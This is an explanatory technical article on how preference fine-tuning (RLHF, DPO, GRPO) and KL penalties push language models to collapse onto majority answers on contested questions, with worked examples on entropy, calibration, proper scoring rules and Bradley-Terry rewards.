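# Preference fine-tuning and the loss of calibrated spread on contested questions

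## What spread on a contested question means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. A contested question is one on which informed people disagree and no agreed fact settles the answer. On such a question, the model can assign probability to several answers, and its spread is how that probability is divided among them. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the example of a question that asks for the best way to reduce income inequality and offers four options: (A) a higher minimum wage, (B) more education and job training, (C) a universal basic income, and (D) tax cuts for the wealthy, meant to encourage hiring. They imagine a survey in which 55% of people choose A, 20% B, 15% C and 10% D.

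One model might answer in those shares, while another might put 99% of its probability on A. A is the modal (most probable) answer for both, so a person who asked each model once would more often than not get A from both. Among a thousand users, however, the first model would give about 450 an answer other than A, and the second would give about ten. The second pattern is collapse, and tuning on human preferences tends to push models towards it.

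### From a prompt to probabilities

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampler draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A setting called temperature controls how the sampler draws. The sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged at a temperature of 1 and always takes the most probable token at 0.

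When a question has lettered options, most of the information is in the model's probabilities at the position where the letter goes. Suppose a model gives 0.44 to "A", 0.16 to "B", 0.12 to "C" and 0.08 to "D", with the other 0.20 going to openings such as "Sure" or "As an AI". Researchers usually divide the four letter probabilities by their sum, 0.80, which gives 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. This hides how much probability the letters had in total. A model with only 2% of its probability on the four letters, in the same proportions, would produce the same figures while almost never answering with a letter.

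Spread is harder to measure in free text, because many strings can express the same answer. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, note that "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" describe the same event, so their probabilities should be added, but it is unclear how to count "probably heads".

### What each stage of training does

A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which a base model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in text. Post-training is all the training that comes after this stage.

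- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues the same next-token training on example prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to answer instead of merely continuing.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** starts from comparisons in which a rater prefers one response to another. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the language model then learns to write responses that score well. A penalty, whose strength papers write as β, charges the model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model.
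- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** aims at the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. It works straight from the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.
- **Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** replaces the rater with a test, such as whether a maths result is correct or a program runs. No such test exists for the income question, so this stage can change the answer to it only indirectly.

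Companies rarely run these stages once each in a fixed order. Lambert describes training recipes with many rounds, including recent ones in which a lab trains specialist models and then distils their skills into a single model. Comparing a released base model with the assistant built from it therefore measures the combined effect of all the training in between.

### Putting a number on spread

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, without comparing it to a target. For probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Four equally likely options give 2 bits, the maximum for four options, and certainty gives 0. The imagined survey has an entropy of 1.68 bits. The 99% model has an entropy of 0.10 bits if it splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other options.

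Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no overlap. The survey and the 99% model differ by 0.44 on option A and by another 0.44 across the other three options, so the total variation is half of 0.88, or 0.44. This means 44% of the model's probability would have to move to other options to match the survey.

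Jensen-Shannon divergence also compares two distributions. It is the mean of their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences from the average of the two. It ranges from 0 to 1 in bits, though some papers use natural logarithms, which make the maximum 0.69. It is more sensitive than total variation to the loss of a minority answer. When a model cuts an option from 10% to zero, that option adds 0.05 bits to the divergence, while an option cut from 55% to 45%, also a ten-point drop, adds about 0.004.

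| Shares for A / B / C / D | Entropy (bits) | Total variation from survey | Jensen-Shannon from survey (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 (the survey) | 1.68 | 0 | 0 |
| 99 / 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10 / 15 / 20 / 55 | 1.68 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The last row shows a limitation of entropy, which stays the same when the probabilities swap places (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*). A model that puts 55% on favouring tax cuts for the wealthy has the same entropy as the survey, yet it is further from the survey than the collapsed model is. High entropy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model represents anybody's views. The even split is also a useful baseline, because a model that scores worse than 0.30 here does worse than one that ignores the question.

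### Two kinds of calibration

The word "calibration" covers two different properties, and papers on this subject use both.

Confidence calibration means that stated probabilities match how often predictions come true. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Distributional calibration means that the shares of a model's answers match a stated target. A model that answers the income question in the shares 55/20/15/10 is calibrated in this sense to that survey, whether or not raising the minimum wage would work best.

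The usual measure of the first is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by the model's confidence in its top choice, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Pavlovic works through an example with nine inputs that a model labels as cat, dog or toad. Two fall in the bin from 40% to 60% confidence, which has a gap of 0.045, and four fall in the next bin, which has a gap of 0.0625. The other three fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 87% but only two of the three labels are correct, so the gap is 0.20. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.104.

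A model that reproduces the survey exactly can still have a high expected calibration error. Calculating this error requires a correct answer, and the common practice is to use the majority's. The model's top choice, A, therefore counts as correct every time, but the model gives it only 55% confidence, so the error is 0.45. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used roughly 1,500 pairs of sentences on which 100 people each had voted whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An ideal classifier that output the exact vote shares had an error of 0.25, while an ordinary fine-tuned model had an error of 0.14 even though it matched the votes less closely.

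A model can also have zero calibration error and still fail to match the spread of human answers. For example, a model might put 90% on one option for each of ten questions whose surveys all split 55/20/15/10. If that option is the most popular one in nine of the ten, the model's confidence matches its accuracy and the calibration error is zero, but its probabilities still differ from every survey by at least 0.35 in total variation. Baan and colleagues saw a milder version when they rescaled their fine-tuned model's probabilities with a single temperature. Calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, while average total variation from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

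Part of the problem comes from treating the majority answer as the correct one. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead scores models on how well they predict individual people's answers. The survey-matching model does well on this measure because it gives A 55% confidence and 55% of respondents chose A. But averaging across questions can still hide errors. If A has 75% support on one question and 35% on another, a model that says 55% both times gets a perfect score despite being off by 20 percentage points on each. Researchers often also report a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when one reports one's true probabilities.

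### Four places to read spread

None of these measures specifies how to obtain the model's distribution. Researchers use four sources, which can give sharply different results for the same model.

**Answer-token probabilities** take the least computation to measure, since a single pass gives the whole distribution, but they may not match what the model goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 public-opinion questions to six tuned models and compared the most probable first letter with the written answer. The two differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, partly because it so often refused to answer, and 13% of the time for the largest. When the prompt contained a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", the largest model's first-token probabilities favoured C on about 85% of questions, though its written answers were more evenly spread.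 These are old models and the mismatch shrank with size, so the percentages probably don't carry over to current ones. Many current models also write out long reasoning first, so the probability of the final letter depends on which line of reasoning was sampled.

**Repeated sampling**, which means asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers, comes closest to measuring what a population of users receives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer survey questions in the role of a described person, 50 times for each pairing of person and question. In 57% of the pairings it gave the same answer all 50 times. When they asked it to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, it chose the 70% option in all 200 attempts. Sampling is also noisy. Meister, Guestrin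 and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, calculated that 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by an average of 0.115 in total variation by chance alone.

**Stated percentages** come from asking the model directly how a group would divide. Meister and colleagues compared this method with others on survey questions and on people's interest in particular books. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.55 when measured by token probabilities, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 simulated answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. An even split scored 0.36, so whether GPT-4 appears to do better than an uninformed guess depends on the method.

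In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests, most general-purpose models do better when they state percentages than when they are sampled, but models tuned to imitate human behaviour tend to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second by sampling and last by stated percentages. A stated distribution can also be stable without being correct. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to distribute air travellers over 300 American airports. Each model's top choices settled quickly under repetition, but Llama models of different sizes differed from one another by 0.36 to 0.50 in Jensen-Shannon terms, a larger difference than any caused by changing the traveller or the season in the prompt. There is a similar dispute about measuring confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows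 that the measuring procedure can determine whether token probabilities or stated confidence looks better calibrated, even for identical answers.

Wagner and Abend argue that anyone who wants the probabilities of events should use a model's stated percentages rather than its token probabilities. They reason that training a model to respond well pushes it towards the best response. If a coin is biased towards heads, the best prediction of the next toss is always heads, so token probabilities that reflect this are not an error. This argument seems right for event probabilities. But a stated split of 55/20/15/10 shows only that the model can describe a divided public. It may still answer A every time a user asks which policy is best, and detecting that requires looking at the answers themselves.

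The fourth source of spread is **the range of views covered in one response**. A reply may make the case for all four policies and choose none. A method that counts answer letters would discard that reply, and repeated samples would look alike because each surveys the same options. For contested yes-or-no questions, Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, use a language model to label each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The label "both" shows that two sides appear, but not how much weight each gets.

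### Three kinds of pluralism

The relevant meaning of spread depends on what one wants from the model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims that a model could meet independently.

Under Overton pluralism, a single response, or set of responses, should contain every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions a public regards as acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if evidence verifies it conclusively or an overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it, and *reasonable* if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive or a significant share of the population would agree. A reply to the income question that explains all four options would qualify if all four are reasonable. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and including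 too many produces false balance. Overton pluralism is naturally measured by the views a single response covers.

Steerable pluralism requires the model to adopt a perspective on request. If told to answer as a supporter of basic income, it should argue faithfully for C. A model could do this even if its default answer had collapsed completely, so that it always said A without instructions but represented every other viewpoint well when asked. Testing for steerability therefore requires varying the prompt, because resampling the plain question cannot reveal it. The roadmap warns of caricature, in which a response based on a broad label such as a nationality or party ignores differences among the people it describes.

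Distributional pluralism, or distributional calibration, means that a model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. This is a stricter standard than coverage, since a model answering 97/1/1/1 can give all four answers and still miss the survey by 0.42. Sorensen and colleagues see its main use in simulating or studying populations, and they concede that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. A model that matches a population also repeats its harmful opinions in proportion, unless a filter removes them. A survey on income inequality would presumably give different results in Denmark and Texas, and the roadmap leaves open which population a general-purpose assistant with users in both places should match.

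## Why scoring rules keep a distribution and rewards pick a winner

Suppose a forecaster states how likely a randomly chosen person is to pick each of the four options in the income question. Once the person answers, a scoring rule assigns the forecast a number based on that answer. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution q cannot improve the expected score by reporting any other distribution p. The rule is strictly proper if every other report makes the expected score worse.

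A scoring rule must be strictly proper, not just proper, to discourage collapse. For example, one proper rule awards a point whenever the forecast's most probable option turns out to be the answer. If 55% of people choose A, every forecast that ranks A first earns 0.55 on average, whether it gives A 55% or 99%. An honest forecast and one that has collapsed onto A therefore both get the best possible average score.

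### Two strictly proper rules and a proof

The log score and the Brier score are both strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery write them as rewards, while machine-learning papers usually flip the sign and treat them as losses, so that lower is better. If option i is the answer, the losses are:

- **Log loss:** −ln p_i
- **Brier (quadratic) loss:** (1 − p_i)² + the sum of p_j² over all the other options j

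The log loss depends only on the probability of the option that occurred, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier loss depends on the probabilities of all the options and never exceeds 2. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trains a model on the sum of the two losses to combine their properties.

The proof for the Brier loss takes a few lines. Multiplying out the square gives a loss of 1 − 2p_i + Σp_j² when option i occurs. If the options really occur with probabilities q, the average loss is

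1 − 2Σq_i p_i + Σp_i² = Σ(p_i − q_i)² + (1 − Σq_i²).

The bracket on the right does not contain p, so the forecaster cannot change it. The other term is a sum of squares, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the true distribution is the single best report. The average log loss splits similarly into the entropy of q, which is fixed, and the KL divergence between q and p, which is zero only when they match.

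### Next-token training uses the log loss

At each position in a training text, a base model's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is the log loss, with the whole vocabulary as the list of options. Because token probabilities multiply, the losses along a text add up to −ln of the probability of the whole text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes supervised training in the same terms, as minimizing the model's divergence from the distribution of its training data.

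Suppose 1,000 training passages open with the same sentence about reducing inequality, and 400 go on to recommend a higher minimum wage, 300 education, 200 a basic income and 100 tax cuts. A model gets the lowest average loss on the next step by giving those continuations probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. In practice, long passages rarely share an opening word for word, so the model has to generalize from passages with similar openings. The proof above does not guarantee that it generalizes well.

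Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect good calibration anyway. They consider a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence. The model could lower its loss by giving its top answer somewhat less probability whenever its confidence is 70%. If we count each answer only as right or wrong, moving from 70% to 60% lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats per question (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). Long training on the log loss should already have made such an easy improvement.

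They prove that confidence calibration is equivalent to having no gains of this type left. They assume that training exhausts these gains, but have only partial proofs that it does. For training to do so, the model must also be able to predict its likely answer before it writes the first word, because the adjustment has to start there. Their experiments fit this condition. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on factual and mathematical questions when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably when they wrote out their reasoning first.

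Those questions have correct answers, but on a contested question the log loss pulls the model towards the share of each answer in its training text, which may differ from the share in a population. A person who posts a hundred comments about the minimum wage counts a hundred times in that text, and people who never write about it are left out.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, looked for this gap using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. At least 1,500 survey respondents had given their view of each ruling. The researchers sampled 30 answers per case from each of eight models, searched five large training collections for documents on the same cases, and had a Llama 3 model rate how far each document supported the Court. The models' leanings correlated strongly with those of the training collections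 but showed no strong correlation with the survey. This is indirect evidence about base models, since all eight had gone through some fine-tuning and only two had certainly trained on the exact collection they were compared with.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those of models across eight policy issues. Correlations like these show that models lean the way their data leans, but not that they give each view the same share as the data does.

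### Expected reward is linear

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which here is a rule for choosing answers. If the policy gives answer i with probability p_i, and that answer earns r_i on average, the expected reward is Σp_i r_i. This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the largest reward, and it equals the largest only when all the probability is on answers that earn it.

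Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A changes the expected reward by 0.01 × (r_A − r_B), however much probability A already has. If A has the higher average reward, the expected reward is therefore highest when all of B's probability has moved to A. This is true whether the average rewards are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.9 and 0.1. Under the log loss, adding probability to option i reduces the expected loss at a rate of q_i/p_i, where q_i is the option's target probability and p_i is the probability the model gives it. This rate falls as p_i rises. When p equals q, the rate is 1 for every option, so moving probability between options can't reduce the expected loss.

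Suppose a model answering the income question receives a reward of 1 when its answer matches that of a randomly chosen respondent, and 0 otherwise. Each option's average reward is then its share of the survey responses. Always answering A earns 0.55 on average, while sampling answers in proportion to those shares earns 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.375.

| Model's shares for A / B / C / D | Average log loss (nats) | Average Brier loss | Average reward for agreeing |
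|---|---|---|---|
| 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 (the survey) | 1.17 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 2.09 | 0.865 | 0.538 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Both losses are lowest for the survey's own shares and highest for certainty in A. The log loss for certainty is infinite because 45% of respondents choose an option that the model gave zero probability. But the reward is highest for certainty, even though it is based on the same respondents and counts the minority's answers in full.

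This reward is a scoring rule, but an improper one. When the respondent has chosen option i, the model agrees with probability p_i, so its expected reward is p_i. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and note that it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the most likely outcomes. In their example, the truth is a standard normal distribution. A forecaster who reports this distribution honestly scores 0.28 on average, while one who reports a narrow spike at the centre can average nearly 0.40.

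Korbak and colleagues apply the argument to whole texts. Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the text or texts with the highest reward. They stress that this would happen even if training explored every possible text equally and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A more accurate reward model would therefore not prevent collapse, though it might change which answer the policy produces.

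The same reasoning applies to questions with checkable answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a reward of 1 for a correct answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as a confident correct answer, and penalizes a wrong answer no more than declining to answer. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, likewise expect a model trained on such a reward to be overconfident. The problem is this choice of reward, since a reward can include a strictly proper score.

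### How an early lead grows

When answers tie, linearity does not determine how a model divides probability among them. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that, for checkable answers, every way of dividing probability among the correct ones earns the same maximum reward. Likewise, if raters like A and B equally and dislike C and D, a model that always gives A earns as much reward as one that alternates between A and B. The training process then determines the split, and it tends to favour whichever answer is already more common.

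Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with a stripped-down model in which the policy picks one answer from a list. Each answer has an adjustable score z_i, which softmax converts into the probability p_i. Training raises or lowers each score in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. Raising z_i increases p_i and shrinks the other probabilities, and the net effect on expected reward works out as p_i(r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. The difference r_i − r̄ is the answer's advantage, a_i. The gap between two answers therefore changes at the rate

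d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability, because the policy is updated on an answer only as often as it samples that answer. An answer that is ahead in probability gets larger updates, which increase its lead.

Suppose a policy starts with probabilities of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% for answers A, B, C and D, and the reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D. The average reward is 0.75, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.25. But A's score rises at a rate of 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.1375, while B's rises at only 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. A's score rises so much faster that B's probability starts to fall, even though both answers earn the same reward.

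If every answer earns exactly the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling collapse inevitable under expected reward, including when rewards are equal. In the example, A gains on B only because C and D lower the average reward, and the drift weakens as C and D disappear.

The early leader does not always win in the idealized version either. If A's reward were 0.9 and B's were 1, A's lead would still grow at first, since 0.55 × 0.205 is more than 0.20 × 0.305. But once C and D had almost vanished, the average reward would rise above 0.9, A's advantage would turn negative, and B would start to catch up.

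Real training uses a limited number of samples, which makes such a recovery less likely. Lochab and colleagues study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. In a group of eight, an answer with a probability of 1% has less than an 8% chance of appearing even once. When it doesn't appear, nothing raises its probability, which falls as training reinforces the answers that do appear.

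Random sampling can also lead GRPO to favor one of several equally likely correct answers. In a small simulation with three correct answers that began with equal probabilities, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO amplified whichever answer happened to be sampled most, until it dominated. This happens only if some sampled answers are wrong. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group average and GRPO makes no update.

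A lead can also come from the number of ways to reach an outcome. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy in a grid world with two destinations of equal reward, one with 35 paths to it and the other with 7. The policy reached both early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the destination with more paths, despite a bonus for keeping entropy high. Something similar could happen in language if one answer can be phrased in many more ways than another, since each phrasing adds to the answer's starting probability.

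These settings are small and artificial, whereas a language model's answers share parameters, so training on one also shifts others. An exact tie is also less likely with a reward model, which gives graded scores, than with a pass/fail test. The biggest difference is that preference tuning penalizes moving away from the reference model, while Lochab and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their analysis. With the penalty, the optimum keeps at least a little probability on every answer the reference model could give.

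## How preference tuning turns a majority into near-unanimity

The KL penalty can leave a minority answer with a probability too small for any user to notice. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a reply that recommends a higher minimum wage, 20% prefer one that recommends job training, and the reference model gives the two replies equal probability. At a common penalty strength, the optimal policy produces the minimum-wage reply 99.9999% of the time. This result follows from two formulas, one that turns votes into rewards and one that trades reward against the penalty.

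### From votes to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons, gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that y beats a rival y′ with probability

p = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)).

Rearranging gives r(y) − r(y′) = ln(p / (1 − p)). An even split between raters therefore means a score gap of 0, an 80/20 split means a gap of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and a 99/1 split means a gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.60.

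The reward model learns these scores by minimizing the log loss on the raters' votes. As Slocum and colleagues point out, log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the best reward model for an 80/20 split predicts 80/20. The size of the gap between the two answers' scores still reflects the disagreement. The spread disappears when the language model trains against those scores.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

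RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. It is linear in the policy's probabilities, so maximising it alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref, which is zero when the policy is identical to π_ref.

To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

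π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, reaching zero only when the two distributions match. π* is therefore the single best policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this kind of training is distribution matching, with π* as the target. If π* is concentrated on one answer, a policy trained to the optimum will collapse onto that answer.

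Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × exp((r(y) − r(y′)) / β).

### Rater shares raised to the power 1/β

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap r(y) − r(y′) is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the exponential in the last formula equals (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). Slocum and colleagues write the result as π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β). They say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. With an 80/20 split and β = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one.

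The same holds for DPO. It fits β times the change in the log-odds between two responses directly to the votes, so an 80/20 split again requires the log-odds to change by 1.39/β.

For questions with more than two answers, Slocum and colleagues assume that e^r(y) is proportional to the share of people who would put y first. The last column of the table applies this assumption to the income survey. Each cell shows how likely the best policy is to give the most popular answer when the reference model gives every answer the same probability.

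| β | Raters split 51/49 | Raters split 80/20 | Raters split 55/20/15/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 80% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 94% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99.9999% | 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Preference tuning turns a clear majority into near-unanimity at any β in the usual range, but it does the same to a near-tie only at the bottom of that range. A 52/48 split becomes 69/31 at β = 0.1, and the majority share reaches 99.97% only at β = 0.01. Slocum and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect when they say that the best policy would pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if raters had no strong preference between them.

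The scale of the reward matters too, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β. A developer who doubles every reward and leaves β at 0.1 raises the rater shares to the 20th power instead of the 10th. The same β = 0.1 reported in two papers may therefore amplify majorities by quite different amounts.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues say it does, while Sinha and colleagues argue that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward and that the penalty opposes it. Both positions are compatible with the formula. The negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average of ln π_ref(y) over the policy's own answers (*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, 2025). The first term rewards spread, and the second rewards answers that the reference model already found likely. Sinha and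 colleagues seem right about where the pressure comes from, since a larger β always weakens the effect of reward. Slocum and colleagues make the narrower point that one coefficient controls both terms, so a developer can't increase the reward for spread without also increasing the reward for answers the reference model favored.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that, with the penalty, the best policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a million, so the proof doesn't rule out near-unanimity.

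### When the reference model's own lean survives

Now suppose that the reference model is no longer neutral and gives A only 1% and B 99%, while raters favour A by 80 to 20 and the reward model has learned this perfectly. At β = 1, the setting that reproduced the raters' shares in the table, the odds for A are 4 × 1/99, so A ends up with only about 4%, even though 80% of raters prefer it. In the extreme case, an answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero however popular it is with raters. This effect is called preference collapse, and better reward modelling doesn't prevent it, because the reward model in this example already has no error.

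Lowering β to 0.1 overcomes the reference model's lean but raises the probability of A too far, to 99.99%. A β of about 0.23 would give 80%. But on a question where the reference model is neutral, β must be 1 to match the raters, so no single setting works for both questions.

A small difference in token probabilities can make one reply much more likely than another. If a reference model gives tokens a typical probability of 0.50 in one 200-token reply and 0.49 in another, the first reply is 57 times as likely as the second. An opinion's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that express it, so opinions may be less unbalanced than individual replies.

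GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that earn exactly the same reward. The exponential in the ratio formula is then 1, so the ratio between the answers' probabilities is the same in the tuned model as in the reference model. An answer that started out 15 times as likely as its rival stays 15 times as likely, whatever the value of β. On a question where raters divide evenly, the tuned model would keep whatever lean it had picked up earlier.

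When β is small, even a small difference in reward can make one answer far more likely than another. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal answers more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. When the answer with the higher reward has the lower reference probability, β determines which answer the tuned model favors. In one of their simulations, one answer had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95, and another had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05. By the formula, the higher-reward answer should become the more likely one when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

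A natural suggestion is to reverse the direction of the penalty. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own answers. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it punishes a policy for neglecting anything the reference model would have written. Textbooks describe forward KL as "mass covering" for this reason. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook contrast applies when one fits a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated distribution. A language model is flexible enough to fit either target closely, so what matters is the target itself. With forward KL the target is

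π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the 80/20 split with a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, this works out at 96.5% for the majority answer. The minority keeps 3.5%, vastly more than one in a million but still far below 20%, and at β = 0.01 it keeps less than 0.4%. Equal rewards still preserve the reference model's imbalance. Forward KL softens the exaggeration, then, without making the model match its raters.

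### What the votes record

The explanation so far takes the raters' shares at face value. But the reward model is trained only on which response won each comparison, and the same 80/20 split can have several quite different causes.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from a paragraph about the grant and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 units, the paragraph brings an average gain of 3.2 units but loses the vote 80 to 20. A reward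 model trained on the pooled votes scores an answer with the paragraph 1.39 lower than one without it, whether the low-income students gain 20 units or 2,000.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives. The rewards also rank responses by average benefit if people differ only by random noise that follows the same distribution for every response. In general, though, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

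Under the Borda rule, the most popular answer can lose. Suppose that in the income survey, A's supporters rank the other answers in the order B, C, D. Everyone else puts A last, supporters of C and D put B second, and supporters of B prefer C to D. A wins 55% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins only 45% against A, but it wins 85% against C and 90% against D, for an average of 73%. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives B the highest reward, and at β = 0.1 with a neutral reference model the best policy answers B about 99.8% of the time. Only 20% of the raters put B first, and a majority preferred A to it. The power law in the previous table does not apply here because it assumes that first-choice shares determine every pairwise contest, which is not true of these votes.

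Pooling mixes standards as well as people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which people judged which reply was more helpful in half the comparisons and which was more harmless in the other half. They then tested each model on pairs that set a safe reply against a harmful one, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The model trained only on harmlessness votes scored the harmful reply higher in 4% of pairs, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness votes and 25% for the model trained on both.

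The problem can also occur without a reward model. Nash learning from human feedback works with pairwise preferences directly, but *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) constructs a population of nearly equal groups in which both this method and RLHF put all their probability on one response, however small the largest group's lead.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour conventional wording, a tendency they call typicality bias. They connect it to psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and more readily believe what is easy to read. To test this, they used 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Replies to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get higher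 helpfulness ratings. The fitted weight on log-probability, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

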